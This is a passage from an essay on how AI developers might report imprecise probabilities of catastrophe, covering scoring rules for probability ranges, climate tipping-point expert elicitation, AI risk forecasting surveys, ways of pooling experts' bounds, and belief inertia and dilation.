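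It also requires a different best action for every probability. In the simulation, the action can be any number from 0 to 1, but a release decision has only two options. Suppose a regulator allows release when the resolved probability is below 1%. A forecaster who believes 0.1% to 0.5% can report 0 to 0.9% instead, and the regulator will make the same decision whatever weight it draws. The regulator would also have to follow the lottery, so for some ranges a random number would decide whether a model is released. A developer acting as its own forecaster could also profit far more from a release than from any share the regulator would pay.

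Even where the conditions hold, the reward for honesty about rare events is tiny. If a report is off by a at the lower end and by b at the upper end, the extra expected penalty with squared error is

(a² + ab + b²) / 3.

If a penalty of 1 is worth $1 million, the developer whose gambles imply a range of 0.025% to 2% loses about $33 by halving the upper bound to 1% and two cents by dropping the lower bound to zero. Single probabilities are hardly better protected against misreporting, since someone who believes 1% and reports 0.5% loses $25.

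*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest work on scoring credal sets as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational protocol. The paper is a more practical attempt to let users choose how cautious a prediction should be.

Schervish and colleagues propose a simpler method, which keeps an ordinary score such as Brier's and asks which single forecasts the person would consider submitting. If the person admits every forecast that is best under some probability in their set, the answers reproduce the set exactly, including any gaps. Someone torn between a worldview that implies 1% and one that implies 50% would list only those two numbers. But the answers depend on the person's decision rule. Someone who follows maximin names just one number, the point in their range closest to one half, which for the developer is 2%. The score also penalizes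 only the forecast the person submits, so it gives them no reason to list the others.

### Charging for bad bets and missed ones

*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek 2023) directly scores the set of gambles a person accepts. Once the outcome is known, accepting a gamble that lost counts as one kind of error, and leaving out a gamble that gained counts as another. A cautious person makes fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second. Konek's scores add up both kinds, and larger losses and missed gains count for more.

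A reduced version with only one ticket shows the trade-off. Someone with a range from l to u buys the ticket at any price below l and sells it at any price above u. Add up the errors over all prices from 0 to 1, and count accepted losses m times as heavily as missed gains. Leaving out a constant factor, the penalties are

- m × (1 − u)² + (1 − l)² if the event happens,
- m × l² + u² if it doesn't.

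When m is 1 and the two ends coincide, this is twice the Brier score. With m at 1, a range always scores worse than its midpoint, whatever the outcome, so nobody has a reason to report one. Raising m rewards reporting a range, even for forecasters who are sure of their probability. With m at 4, a forecaster who believes exactly 0.1 does best by reporting a range of about 0.027 to 0.308, and the width of that range comes entirely from the score.

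Konek includes an example with unequal weights of this kind. He aims to find, for any coherent set of gambles, a score under which no rival set is sure to do better, but he makes only partial progress. Whoever sets the score must therefore decide how much caution to reward before seeing the forecasts. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* makes the related point that only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule favour ranges at all.

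Epidemiologists have used scores for ranges in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as Konek describes, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected intervals for cases, hospitalizations and deaths. It penalized each forecast by the width of its interval plus, if the true figure fell outside the interval, a multiple of the distance by which it missed (20 for a 90% interval). From November 2021, the organizers used these scores to pick the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks and combine them.

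That worked because new figures kept arriving and because the intervals were for quantities rather than probabilities. The same score would be useless for catastrophe deaths. If the chance of any deaths is 2%, raising the top of the interval from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the penalty for width, but lowers the expected penalty for a miss by at most 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. The best 90% interval is therefore 0 to 0, which leaves out the catastrophe.

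### When the event settles only in disaster

A forecaster who expects a Brier penalty after a catastrophe has the same problem as someone who bets on a catastrophe. If money is worth k times as much after a catastrophe as otherwise, the best report gives odds k times those the forecaster believes in, as with betting prices. If nobody would be around to collect the penalty, the best report is 0 whatever the forecaster believes. Schervish and colleagues mention a related case in which the forecaster's preferred report depends on which of two currencies the Brier score is paid in, because the exchange rate depends on the event.

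A range can't do better here, because the lottery scheme relies on the same kind of payment. If no one ever settles whether the event has happened, as with the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no payment ever falls due. Single probabilities therefore lose their theoretical advantage for the events that developers most need to report on.

A score can reward an honest single probability for an event smaller than a catastrophe, such as a serious incident this year, because we will learn whether it happened. According to Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, forecasting research is effectively limited to forecasts that give numerical probabilities for clearly defined events. A developer could publish such probabilities for incidents and build up a record, though this would be only indirect evidence about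 its judgement of catastrophes.

### The attraction of a wide range

Without a reward for honesty, a developer may widen its range because a wide range is hard to prove wrong. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a test of calibration for ranges. Over a series of forecasts, the number of events that happen should be at least the sum of the lower probabilities and at most the sum of the upper ones, so a forecaster who always says "0 to 1" passes whatever happens.

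The test gives an odd result for rare events. Suppose a developer reports 0.025% to 2% for each of 100 releases. The lower probabilities add up to 0.025 and the upper ones to 2. If there is no catastrophe, the count of 0 is below 0.025, so the developer fails. If there is one catastrophe, it passes. If it had reported 0 to 2%, it would have passed in both cases. Allowing a margin for chance would fix this, but a developer that cares about its record would still have a reason to report a lower probability of zero, even if it believes the risk is real.

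Few developers would publish "0 to 100%", because the upper figure would alarm people. They are more likely to be tempted to publish a reassuringly low upper bound with a lower bound of zero. A range also lets a company stress whichever end suits the audience, such as 0.025% to customers and 2% to investors who might sue. A single figure of 0.5% makes this harder, although it too is compatible with either a catastrophe or a decade without one.

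Regulators could discourage vague reports. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) draws on an idea from insurance, where regulation can amount to checking whether a financial position is acceptable under every scenario in a plausible set. If a developer had to show that a release was acceptable under every distribution in its reported credal set, reporting a wide range could block the release. But developers would then have an incentive to understate the upper bound. If the limit were 1%, a developer that believed the risk was between 0.025% and 2% would want to report an upper bound of 0.9%.

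Outsiders would have to catch this by examining the support for the bound, as METR did with Anthropic's grades. A list of gambles makes that easier than a bare range does, because a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each of the two judgments that produced the developer's 2%. Such a review doesn't test whether the developer believes its own statement.

### What readers make of a range

A developer might avoid reporting ranges for fear that readers will trust it less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on topics such as global warming and immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty, which was given in words or as a numerical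 range. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. That is a good reason to prefer "0.025% to 2%" to "low, but with substantial uncertainty". It also suggests that a developer would lose little trust by reporting a needlessly wide range, though none of the topics was an unprecedented catastrophe.

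People can trust a range without understanding it. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues reported three studies of which values people think likely within a numerical range, and the answers varied a great deal. People who were better with numbers more often pictured a bell curve, with the middle values most likely. Adding a best estimate also made people more likely to picture one. In *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), Dieckmann and colleagues reported two more studies, in which people's motives and worldviews affected which parts of a range they considered likely. The effect shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

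A range derived from gambles comes with no probability distribution over its values and no best estimate. Someone who reads "0.025% to 2%" may still settle on the midpoint, about 1%, or on the geometric mean, about 0.22%. Readers who already fear or dismiss AI risk may choose the end they prefer. The developer can reduce this by stating next to the range that its evidence doesn't favour any value within it.

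## Whether experts' bounds turn out vacuous

Experts who know little about an unprecedented catastrophe may all give probability bounds of 0 to 1, which rule nothing out. The closest test of whether they do this in practice comes from climate science.

### Five tipping points

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which a little extra warming can push part of the climate into a very different state. In the mid-2000s, scientists had little data on these thresholds and limited ability to model them. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked 52 experts about them between October 2005 and April 2006. Following Walley's theory, the researchers asked for a lower and an upper probability of each event.

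They defined each event by the state in which it would end:

| Event | End state |
|---|---|
| Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation | No more convection in the Labrador Sea, and at least 80% less deep water flowing over the ridge between Greenland and Scotland |
| Melting of the Greenland ice sheet | Greenland is largely free of ice |
| Disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet | West Antarctica is an archipelago |
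| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | At least half of today's forest has become seasonal forest, savannah or grassland |
| Shift to a more persistent El Niño | Average conditions resemble those of an El Niño |

The experts judged whether warming up to the year 2200 would *trigger* the change, meaning start it or make a later start inevitable. They didn't have to say when these states would arrive, because an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt. They answered separately for low warming (less than 2 °C above the level of 2000), medium warming (2 to 4 °C) and high warming (more than 4 °C). For the Amazon, they had to assume that people would clear no more than 20% of the forest, which excluded the effects of logging and farming from their answers.

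In the computer questionnaire, experts first said whether triggering or not triggering was more probable. They then ruled out any verbal labels, such as those the UN's climate panel uses, that didn't fit their beliefs. After that, they gave a lower and an upper probability, and the program checked their answers against each other. The researchers later sent everyone the compiled results and let them revise their own answers.

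Lam and Majszak, in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment*, report that the questionnaire also had experts imagine a colleague 20 years in the future judging their work, which was meant to make them wary of narrow ranges. It phrased questions about triggering negatively, to stop experts from anchoring on familiar figures. Nobody pushed the experts towards a consensus during the revision round. According to Kriegler and Hall (2006), in *Imprecise probabilities of triggering tipping points in the earth system*, the instructions also told experts not to make their ranges too narrow. The questionnaire therefore encouraged any expert inclined to answer "0 to 1" to do so.

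### What the climate experts answered

Nine of the 52 experts gave no probabilities, which left 43. Experts could choose which events to comment on, and they declined to give probabilities in 21% of their responses. Some declined for reasons other than ignorance. In ten of 81 responses on the five events, experts said that probabilities were inappropriate, for example because the models disagreed, and in seven they said that the event wouldn't be dangerous.

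A third of the experts' ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and a few covered nearly all of it. Greater expertise evidently didn't produce narrower ranges, since the share covering at least half the scale was slightly higher, at 38%, among "core" experts, who were answering about the event they rated themselves most expert on.

Still, most ranges covered less than half of the scale, and the lower bounds rose steeply with warming. Kriegler and colleagues also used the core experts' answers to calculate bounds on the chance of triggering at least one of the five events:

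| Warming | Individual lower bounds of zero | Pooled lower bound, equal weights | Pooled lower bound, free weights | Pooled upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 71% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.86 with equal weights, otherwise about 1 |
| Medium | 33% | 0.36 | 0.16 | About 1 |
| High | 10% | 0.69 | 0.56 | About 1 |

"Equal weights" means that the researchers averaged the experts' lower bounds for each event, and did the same for their upper bounds. With "free weights", they let each expert's weight vary between zero and twice its equal share, and chose the weights that made the lower bound as low as possible. This gives double weight to the half of the experts with the lowest lower bounds and no weight to the rest. So the figure of 0.56 still holds if only that half should be counted for each event.

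These lower bounds were high enough to matter for policy. For comparison, one well-known economic model of climate damage gave a catastrophic loss of output a probability of 0.012 at 2.5 °C of warming and 0.068 at 6 °C. The researchers concede that the comparison is limited, because nobody knows how much economic damage the tipping points would cause. Even so, the experts' answers gave little support for dismissing the tipping points as remote possibilities.

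The experts were volunteers, and people who worry about tipping points may have been keener to volunteer. Asking about a disaster can also make it seem more likely. The researchers thought that ranges reduced this second bias, because an expert could express concern with a high upper bound and doubt with a lower bound of zero. The table shows that experts often gave a lower bound of zero. The steep decline in zeros as warming increases is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who answers the same question for three levels of warming will naturally give higher answers for higher levels.

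The ranges also differed greatly between experts. On El Niño, the experts split into two groups at higher levels of warming. Two kept their estimates low because comparisons of climate models showed no consistent trend, while others relied on the subset of models that best reproduced the Pacific's present climate. One expert thought the melting of Greenland would probably still be avoidable in 2200 however much the planet warmed. A wide pooled range can therefore come from each expert's own uncertainty, disagreement between experts, or both.

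### Warnings and reassurances

Someone who warns of a catastrophe needs a lower bound. "The probability is at least 0.56" is a serious warning even if the upper bound is 1. A developer that says its model is safe needs an upper bound, and in the climate results it was the upper bounds that ruled out almost nothing.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. The chance that at least one of several events happens is

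- at least as high as the largest of their lower probabilities,
- at most the sum of their upper probabilities, or 1 if the sum is larger.

If five events each have an upper probability of 0.2, the upper probability that at least one occurs can be as high as 1. Kriegler and colleagues refined these limits by asking how one tipping point would affect the chance of another. In 12 of the 20 possible pairings, most respondents expected an effect, and in seven of those they expected the first event to make the second more likely.

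A developer also has to add up the upper bounds for several threats, such as sabotage and biological weapons, but the total stays small when each bound is small. If five threats each have an upper probability of 1 in 1,000, the total is at most 1 in 200. The result depends on whether experts are willing to give upper bounds that low for anything unprecedented.

The climate study provides some evidence that experts will rule out high probabilities, at least under mild conditions. The researchers called an event "remote" for an expert whose upper probability was below 0.1. With low warming, 59% of experts judged the collapse of the Atlantic circulation remote, and 67% judged the El Niño shift remote. For every other combination of event and warming, only a minority judged the event remote. Even with low warming, some experts' upper bounds for Greenland reached 0.9.

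This isn't very encouraging for AI developers, because an upper bound of 0.1 is a hundred times too high to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. The experts were also most willing to call an event remote when the climate stayed close to the one they knew, whereas developers keep releasing models more capable than any before.

Instructions to avoid narrow ranges affect warnings and reassurances differently. Lam and Majszak say that asking experts to imagine a future colleague makes them more likely to underestimate the probability of a tipping point, including its upper bound. That is plausible for the lower bound, but if the prompt widens the range, as the researchers intended, it should raise the upper bound. A warning that experts still give after such a prompt is therefore more credible, while a reassurance is harder to obtain. A developer that copied the climate questionnaire would make its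 own reassurance harder to support, so a reader should check whether it kept the prompts or asked for "best estimates" instead.

### How people answer when they may give a range

Ranges might also be wide because the researchers asked for them. In 2016, researchers added a more neutral set of questions to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Interviewers asked people without dementia for the percentage chance that they would develop it, then asked whether the number was exact or rounded. Anyone who said it was rounded could replace it with an exact number or a range.

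Of 1,255 people, 49% had a single number in mind and 47% did not. Only 6.5% offered a range unprompted, so asking the question in the usual way would have missed most of the people without a single number. Half of the ranges were no wider than 20 percentage points, though about a tenth spanned 80 points or more. People with more education were more likely to give a range, which counts against the idea that ranges come from confusion about percentages.

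About 30% of the people who gave a range chose one that excluded their own first answer. Someone who says "10%" when asked for one number may say "15% to 40%" a minute later. This makes it harder to treat a single stated probability as a rough midpoint of what the speaker believes.

The survey also tested two common guesses about round answers. People who first said 50% were no more likely to give a range than people who gave other answers above zero, though many researchers suspect that "50%" means "I have no idea". Of those who said 0, 73% called it exact.

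A 20-point range is informative for a familiar condition like dementia, where the answer might be 30%, but the same width would make a statement about catastrophic AI risk almost useless. One result from the survey does apply more widely. When interviewers told people to suppose that they knew whether they would develop dementia, far fewer gave ranges for their chance of buying care insurance or entering a nursing home, which suggests that much of their doubt about those outcomes came from doubt about whether they would develop dementia.

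In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* (2013), Millner, Calel and colleagues criticize the tipping-point study for assuming that experts have ranges. They think researchers should first test whether an expert's choices fit a single probability. They ran such a test with 29 climate scientists, using climate sensitivity, the amount the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

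Each scientist named a value that climate sensitivity was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The scientist then chose between bets that paid $50:

1. a red or a blue ball from an urn with 50 of each,
2. climate sensitivity above or below the named value,
3. a red ball from the urn, or climate sensitivity above the named value.

Someone who is indifferent in the first two choices has given every bet an even chance. If they then prefer the urn in the third, no single probability fits all their choices. The researchers also used more complicated versions of these choices for the scientists' 5th and 95th percentile estimates of climate sensitivity.

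Five of the 29 scientists (17%) made choices about the climate that no single probability could explain. Nine did so in a separate test with two urns, one with an unknown mixture of balls. Three of those nine also did so on the climate questions, compared with two of the other 20. The researchers infer that limited knowledge caused the inconsistent choices, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence was somewhat stronger for the highest values of climate sensitivity, which the scientists knew least about.

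Most of the scientists' choices therefore raised no objection to single probabilities. But climate sensitivity is one of the most studied quantities in climate science, and Millner and colleagues expect more conflicts for quantities that scientists understand less well. Their test would be hard to use for an AI catastrophe, because a bet on one has the payment problems described earlier. The dementia survey used a simpler method that avoids their objection, asking people for a number and then whether they really meant it.

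### Single numbers for AI

AI insiders usually state the risk as a single p(doom), according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and they don't all mean the same thing by "doom". As of May 2026, Lohn had not seen anyone explore Belief and Plausibility for AI risk. The best-documented forecasts are single probabilities, so they can show how much people disagree but not how wide a range each person would give.

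The two groups of forecasters whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250 come from a 2023 project that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, all of them experts in the field. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Here are the groups' median answers:

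| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI that outperforms human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

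Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Many participants also said the arguments hadn't caused the small changes in their forecasts.

The table shows roughly where they disagree. Suppose that AI can cause an existential catastrophe this century only if it first becomes as powerful as the third row describes. Dividing the final forecasts by the chance of such AI gives

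0.0012 / 0.90 ≈ 0.13% for the sceptics,

0.20 / 0.88 ≈ 23% for the concerned group.

Nearly the whole disagreement is about what happens once powerful AI exists. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and drove others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

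The definition of the event also matters a great deal. The forecasts for severe harm within 1,000 years differ by a factor of only 1.3. That question covers large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, and the period is long enough to include the slower timetable that the sceptics expect.

The 250-fold gap overstates disagreement among forecasters in general, since the institute chose these people because they disagreed. In an earlier tournament that Lohn cites, the median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. That is almost four times the sceptics' starting figure for existential catastrophe, even though extinction is a narrower event.

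*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a much smaller disaster. It reports forecasts from May and June 2026 on whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%, so the superforecasters were now slightly more pessimistic. The older disagreement could remain, because the chance of an accident that kills 50 people is little evidence about whether humanity survives. But the forecasts do suggest that people can roughly agree on a well-defined AI disaster when they can compare it with ordinary accidents.

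Lohn reports that the researchers on these projects now want future work to give more weight to frameworks other than probability, including belief functions.

### How to ask about an AI catastrophe

A developer could adapt the climate questionnaire to elicit a set of desirable gambles. The questionnaire should start with an event and a deadline, such as "within two years of release, an action by this model leads to more than a million deaths".

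The questions should then depend on scenarios, as the climate questions depended on warming. The scenarios should be ones that experts can picture and that make a large difference to the risk. For example, someone might steal the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run it. The dementia survey suggests that people can be more exact when they can assume a particular scenario has happened.

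Someone still has to judge how likely the scenario is. Kriegler and Hall handled this separately. They used a simple climate model, together with a set of probability distributions from earlier research, to work out a lower and an upper probability for each band of warming. Developers have no comparable model of theft, so they would need experts' bounds for that step as well. With invented numbers, suppose an expert gives these ranges:

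| Judgement | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | 5% | 20% |
| Catastrophe, if someone steals them | 1% | 10% |
| Catastrophe, if nobody steals them | 0% | 0.1% |

The lowest overall probability of a catastrophe is

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.0005,

and the highest is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208.

The expert's range is therefore 0.05% to about 2.1%. Almost all of the upper bound comes from theft, so better security would lower it far more than further study of what happens without a theft.

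The interviewer can get ranges like these with the urn comparisons described earlier, by asking whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from an urn of 10 balls, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000. An expert who answers "less likely" for the urn of 100, "can't say" for 1,000 and "more likely" for 10,000 has given a range of 0.01% to 1%. Each firm answer amounts to accepting a gamble. A series of urns also suits rare events better than a scale from 0 to 100%, on which 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 look the same.

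The interviewer should also ask for direct comparisons, such as whether human misuse is more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe. Separate ranges can fail to capture these judgements, as the three-state example showed.

When an expert won't buy a ticket at some price, the interviewer should ask whether this is a firm refusal or indecision, because only a firm refusal gives the interviewer something to check later.

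A computer can then check the answers by linear programming. Suppose another expert makes three judgements:

- the chance of theft is at least 20%,
- if there is a theft, the chance of a catastrophe is at least 10%,
- the overall chance of a catastrophe is at most 1%.

Each might pass unnoticed on its own. The program turns them into gambles g₁, g₂ and g₃ and looks for weights λ, none of them negative, such that

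λ₁g₁(s) + λ₂g₂(s) + λ₃g₃(s) < 0 in every state s.

Here it would find a combination like this one:

| Gamble | No theft, no catastrophe | No theft, catastrophe | Theft, no catastrophe | Theft and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a theft ticket, bought at a price of 0.2 per ticket | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A catastrophe ticket, bought at 0.1 and called off if there is no theft | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
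| A catastrophe ticket, sold at 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| Sum | −0.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The expert loses in every state, so they must revise at least one judgement. The program can't determine which, and the interviewer shouldn't choose for them. If the expert lowers their minimum probability that a theft would lead to a catastrophe from 10% to 4%, the answers become consistent, but they imply an overall probability of catastrophe between 0.8% and 1%. An expert who felt very unsure may be surprised by such a narrow range and want to weaken another answer. If they had also firmly refused to pay 0.005 for a catastrophe ticket, the program would report another conflict, because the gambles they accepted now commit them to paying up to 0.008.

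After that, each expert should see the others' anonymous answers and reasons and have a chance to revise their own. Kriegler and colleagues regard face-to-face interviews with carefully chosen experts as the best method, but interviews become impractical with large numbers, so they used a questionnaire and many emails instead. An AI developer could probably afford to interview 20 people.

Choosing the experts is harder. Lam and Majszak note that nobody is an expert on every aspect of a climate tipping point, because the consequences cut across several fields. AI has the same problem, and the choice of experts can largely determine the bounds, as the sceptics and the concerned group show. A developer that picks its own panel could get almost any upper bound it wanted. An outside body should choose the panel and, as the tipping-point study did, publish its members' names so that readers can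 look for bias.

The procedure can expose contradictions and show which judgements a bound depends on, but it can't make experts report their beliefs sincerely. No strictly proper scoring rule exists for ranges, and an expert who works for the developer may have reasons to give a low upper bound.

### Combining the answers

A reader will usually want one statement from the whole panel. For simplicity, treat the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project as two people, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The main ways of combining them give very different results:

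| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the gambles that both accept | 0.1% to 25% |
| Combine all the gambles that either accepts | Sure loss |
| Average with equal weights | 12.6% |
| Logarithmic pool with equal weights | 1.8% |

Combining everyone's gambles fails because the sceptic would sell a catastrophe ticket at 0.002 and the concerned person would buy one at 0.24. A group committed to both trades pays 0.24, receives 0.002 and has no ticket left, so it loses 0.238 whatever happens.

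Combining the experts' gambles can work well when their ranges overlap. Suppose one expert gives 0.05% to 2%, another 0.5% to 10% and a third 0.01% to 1%. Their combined gambles imply a range of 0.5% to 1%, which is narrower than any of the three. That would be reasonable if every bound were reliable and each expert knew something the others didn't. But one overconfident expert can narrow the range for the whole panel, and adding a fourth expert who gave 5% to 30% would make the combined gambles incur a sure loss. The method is best used to test whether the experts' statements can all be true at once.

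Keeping only the gambles that everyone accepts never produces a sure loss, as long as each expert is consistent. The group's lower probability is the lowest any expert gave, and its upper probability is the highest. For the three experts with overlapping ranges, these are 0.01% and 10%. The method is fair to everyone, but one expert who answers "0 to 1" makes the result vacuous. This becomes more likely as a developer asks more experts.

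Kriegler and colleagues tried several rules, including a logarithmic pool and one based on betting prices, and settled on averaging because outliers affected it least. In betting terms, averaging lets each of ten experts set the price for a tenth of a ticket, so the group will buy the whole ticket at the average of their buying prices. If nine experts give a lower probability of 1% and the tenth gives zero, the group's lower probability is 0.9%, whereas keeping only the gambles that all ten accept would make it zero.

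Averages are more troublesome for rare events. The equal-weight average of 0.1% and 25% is 12.6%, about half the higher figure and 126 times the lower. The sceptic could lower their estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million and the average would hardly move. This doesn't matter much if someone wants a cautious upper bound, but it makes the average a poor summary of what the two people believe.

A logarithmic pool, which uses geometric means, gives 1.8% and takes into account the order of magnitude of each person's estimate. But if a single expert says exactly 0, the result is 0. Dempster's rule would give about 0.03%, lower than either person's figure, because it treats the two people as independent sources of evidence.

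The order of averaging and updating can also matter. Suppose new evidence is ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if not. If the sceptic and the concerned person each update by Bayes' rule, they move to about 1% and 77%, which average to 39%. If we average first and then update the 12.6%, we get 59%, so an average is a risky starting point for later calculations. The logarithmic pool and the method that keeps only shared gambles each give the same answer in either order.

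Shared gambles also preserve what experts agree on when they disagree about the probability of catastrophe. If everyone thinks that misuse is a likelier cause of catastrophe than misalignment, the group's set keeps that judgement, whatever range it gives for the total. In the 2023 forecasts, for example, the method that gives 0.1% to 25% for an existential catastrophe gives 88% to 90% for powerful AI by 2100. A developer that published only the first range would hide how closely the two groups agree about powerful AI.

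Whatever method it uses, a developer has to decide what to do about experts who won't give probabilities. When asked about a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, 16 climate experts gave ranges and four said that probabilities were inappropriate. Counting those four as "0 to 1" in an equal-weight average of all 20 would keep the upper bound at 0.2 or above, even if the other 16 had called a collapse impossible. The researchers left such experts out of their averages. Doing so has a small effect on a warning, raising the lower bound by a quarter in this example. For a claim of safety, it could remove the main reason for doubt, so a developer that reports an upper bound of 1% should also report how many experts declined to give one.

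## Whether wide bounds narrow as evidence comes in

A developer that reports an upper bound of 2% will hope to report a lower one after another year without a catastrophe. Whether it can depends on the year's evidence and on which probability distributions it included in its credal set at the start.

### Updating one distribution at a time

We update a credal set by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in it and collecting the results. In Walley's approach, we need to update only the corners if the set has finitely many of them, as a triangle does.

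Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% to 60% chance that a skilled attacker could beat its safeguards. Testers attack them for a month and get nowhere. That result was certain if nobody can beat the safeguards and, say, 25% likely if somebody can. A starting probability of x then becomes

0.25x / (0.25x + 1 − x),

so 10% falls to 2.7% and 60% falls to 27%. The range is now about half as wide as before.

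In terms of gambles, the new bounds are the developer's prices for a bet that is called off unless the testers fail. The developer can calculate them from its other prices using Walley's "generalized Bayes rule", provided the lower probability of the evidence was above zero.

The same test leaves the range unchanged for someone who started with 0 to 1. Their set includes a distribution that the test lowered from 99.75% to 99%, and others that started even higher. For any probability we choose, some distribution in the set ends up there after the update.

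### Belief inertia

Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and more evidence doesn't cure it. Take an event with an unknown rate, such as catastrophes per release, and describe opinions about the rate with Beta distributions. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and works as if its owner had already seen α catastrophes and β safe releases. After y catastrophes in n real releases, the probability of a catastrophe at the next one is

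(α + y) / (α + β + n).

Someone who wants to assume as little as possible might admit every Beta distribution. Here are three of them, before and after 1,000 safe releases:

| α | β | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

All three probabilities fell, but the set always contains a distribution that responds less to the data, so the upper bound stays at 1. Bradley, in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, calls this starting point "near-ignorance". It isn't completely vacuous, because under every Beta distribution one catastrophe raises the probability of another, but its bounds on the next release are as uninformative after the data as before.

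The philosopher James Joyce accepts this result. According to Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Joyce thinks that someone who knows nothing about a coin also doesn't know how its tosses should change their opinion. For people who disagree, Joyce mentions the option of excluding distributions that start near 0 or 1, but Vallinder proves that this fails. Suppose we admit only distributions that start between 1% and 10%. One of them has α = 99,000 and β = 901,000. It starts at 9.9%, and 1,000 safe releases lower it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Another has α = 0.01 and β = 0.99, and the same releases lower it from 1% to 0.001%. The safe releases have therefore widened the range from 1–10% to roughly 0–10%.

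Vallinder suggests that learning would be possible if neither parameter could be more than m times the other. That seems to be a mistake, because this rule also limits only the starting probability. With m = 9, it allows α = 900,000 and β = 100,000, which give a probability of 90% at the start and 89.9% after 1,000 safe releases. To allow learning, the rule has to limit α + β, the number of imaginary releases an opinion is based on.

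Vallinder argues more broadly that inertia affects almost everything for people who, like Joyce, want a credal set to contain every distribution that fits the evidence. Before any evidence arrives, nearly every distribution fits, so these people must start with vacuous bounds on every claim that could be true or false. They then keep those bounds unless the evidence logically settles the claim. They can avoid this by excluding the distributions that cause inertia, but the evidence didn't rule those out, and they object to single probabilities for going beyond the evidence.

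Vallinder grants that this is no objection to ranges as such. It has little force against Walley, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought vacuous bounds had little practical use and recommended starting with bounds that are close to vacuous. Someone who starts from accepted gambles can learn only by accepting a gamble that connects one release with the next, such as an offer to sell the catastrophe ticket cheaply after a hundred safe releases. A single probability still has an advantage here, because any one of the Beta distributions will eventually get close to the true rate, however slowly it responds to evidence, while the set of all of them never will.

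### Evidence that widens a range

Dilation, in which evidence widens a range, can happen even to a precise probability. The philosopher Roger White gave the best-known case, which involves a fair coin and a claim X. You are very unsure whether X is true, but White knows. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The coin lands with "X" facing up. You now know that it landed heads if and only if X is true.

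Write x for the probability of X. The coin can show "X" in two ways:

- heads, with X true, which has a probability of x/2,
- tails, with X false, which has a probability of (1 − x)/2.

These add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads is now

(x/2) / (1/2) = x.

If your range for X was 10% to 90%, your probability for heads has widened from exactly 50% to that same range. If the coin had shown "not X", the probability of heads would be 1 minus the probability of X, which also ranges from 10% to 90%.

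White thinks this is absurd. Seeing "X" seems to tell you nothing about the toss, since you have so little idea whether X is true. You also knew in advance that you would have the wide range whichever side you saw. According to the Reflection Principle, your beliefs now should match the beliefs you expect to have later, so you should either have had the wide range from the start or never adopt it. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of ranges must give a compelling reason to reject the principle or admit that a single probability is rational in this case.

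Joyce replies that the side you see is highly relevant. It would be irrelevant only if X had a probability of exactly 50%, and you never said that. Someone who is 90% sure of X should become 90% sure of heads, someone who is 10% sure should become 10% sure of heads, and you haven't ruled out either opinion.

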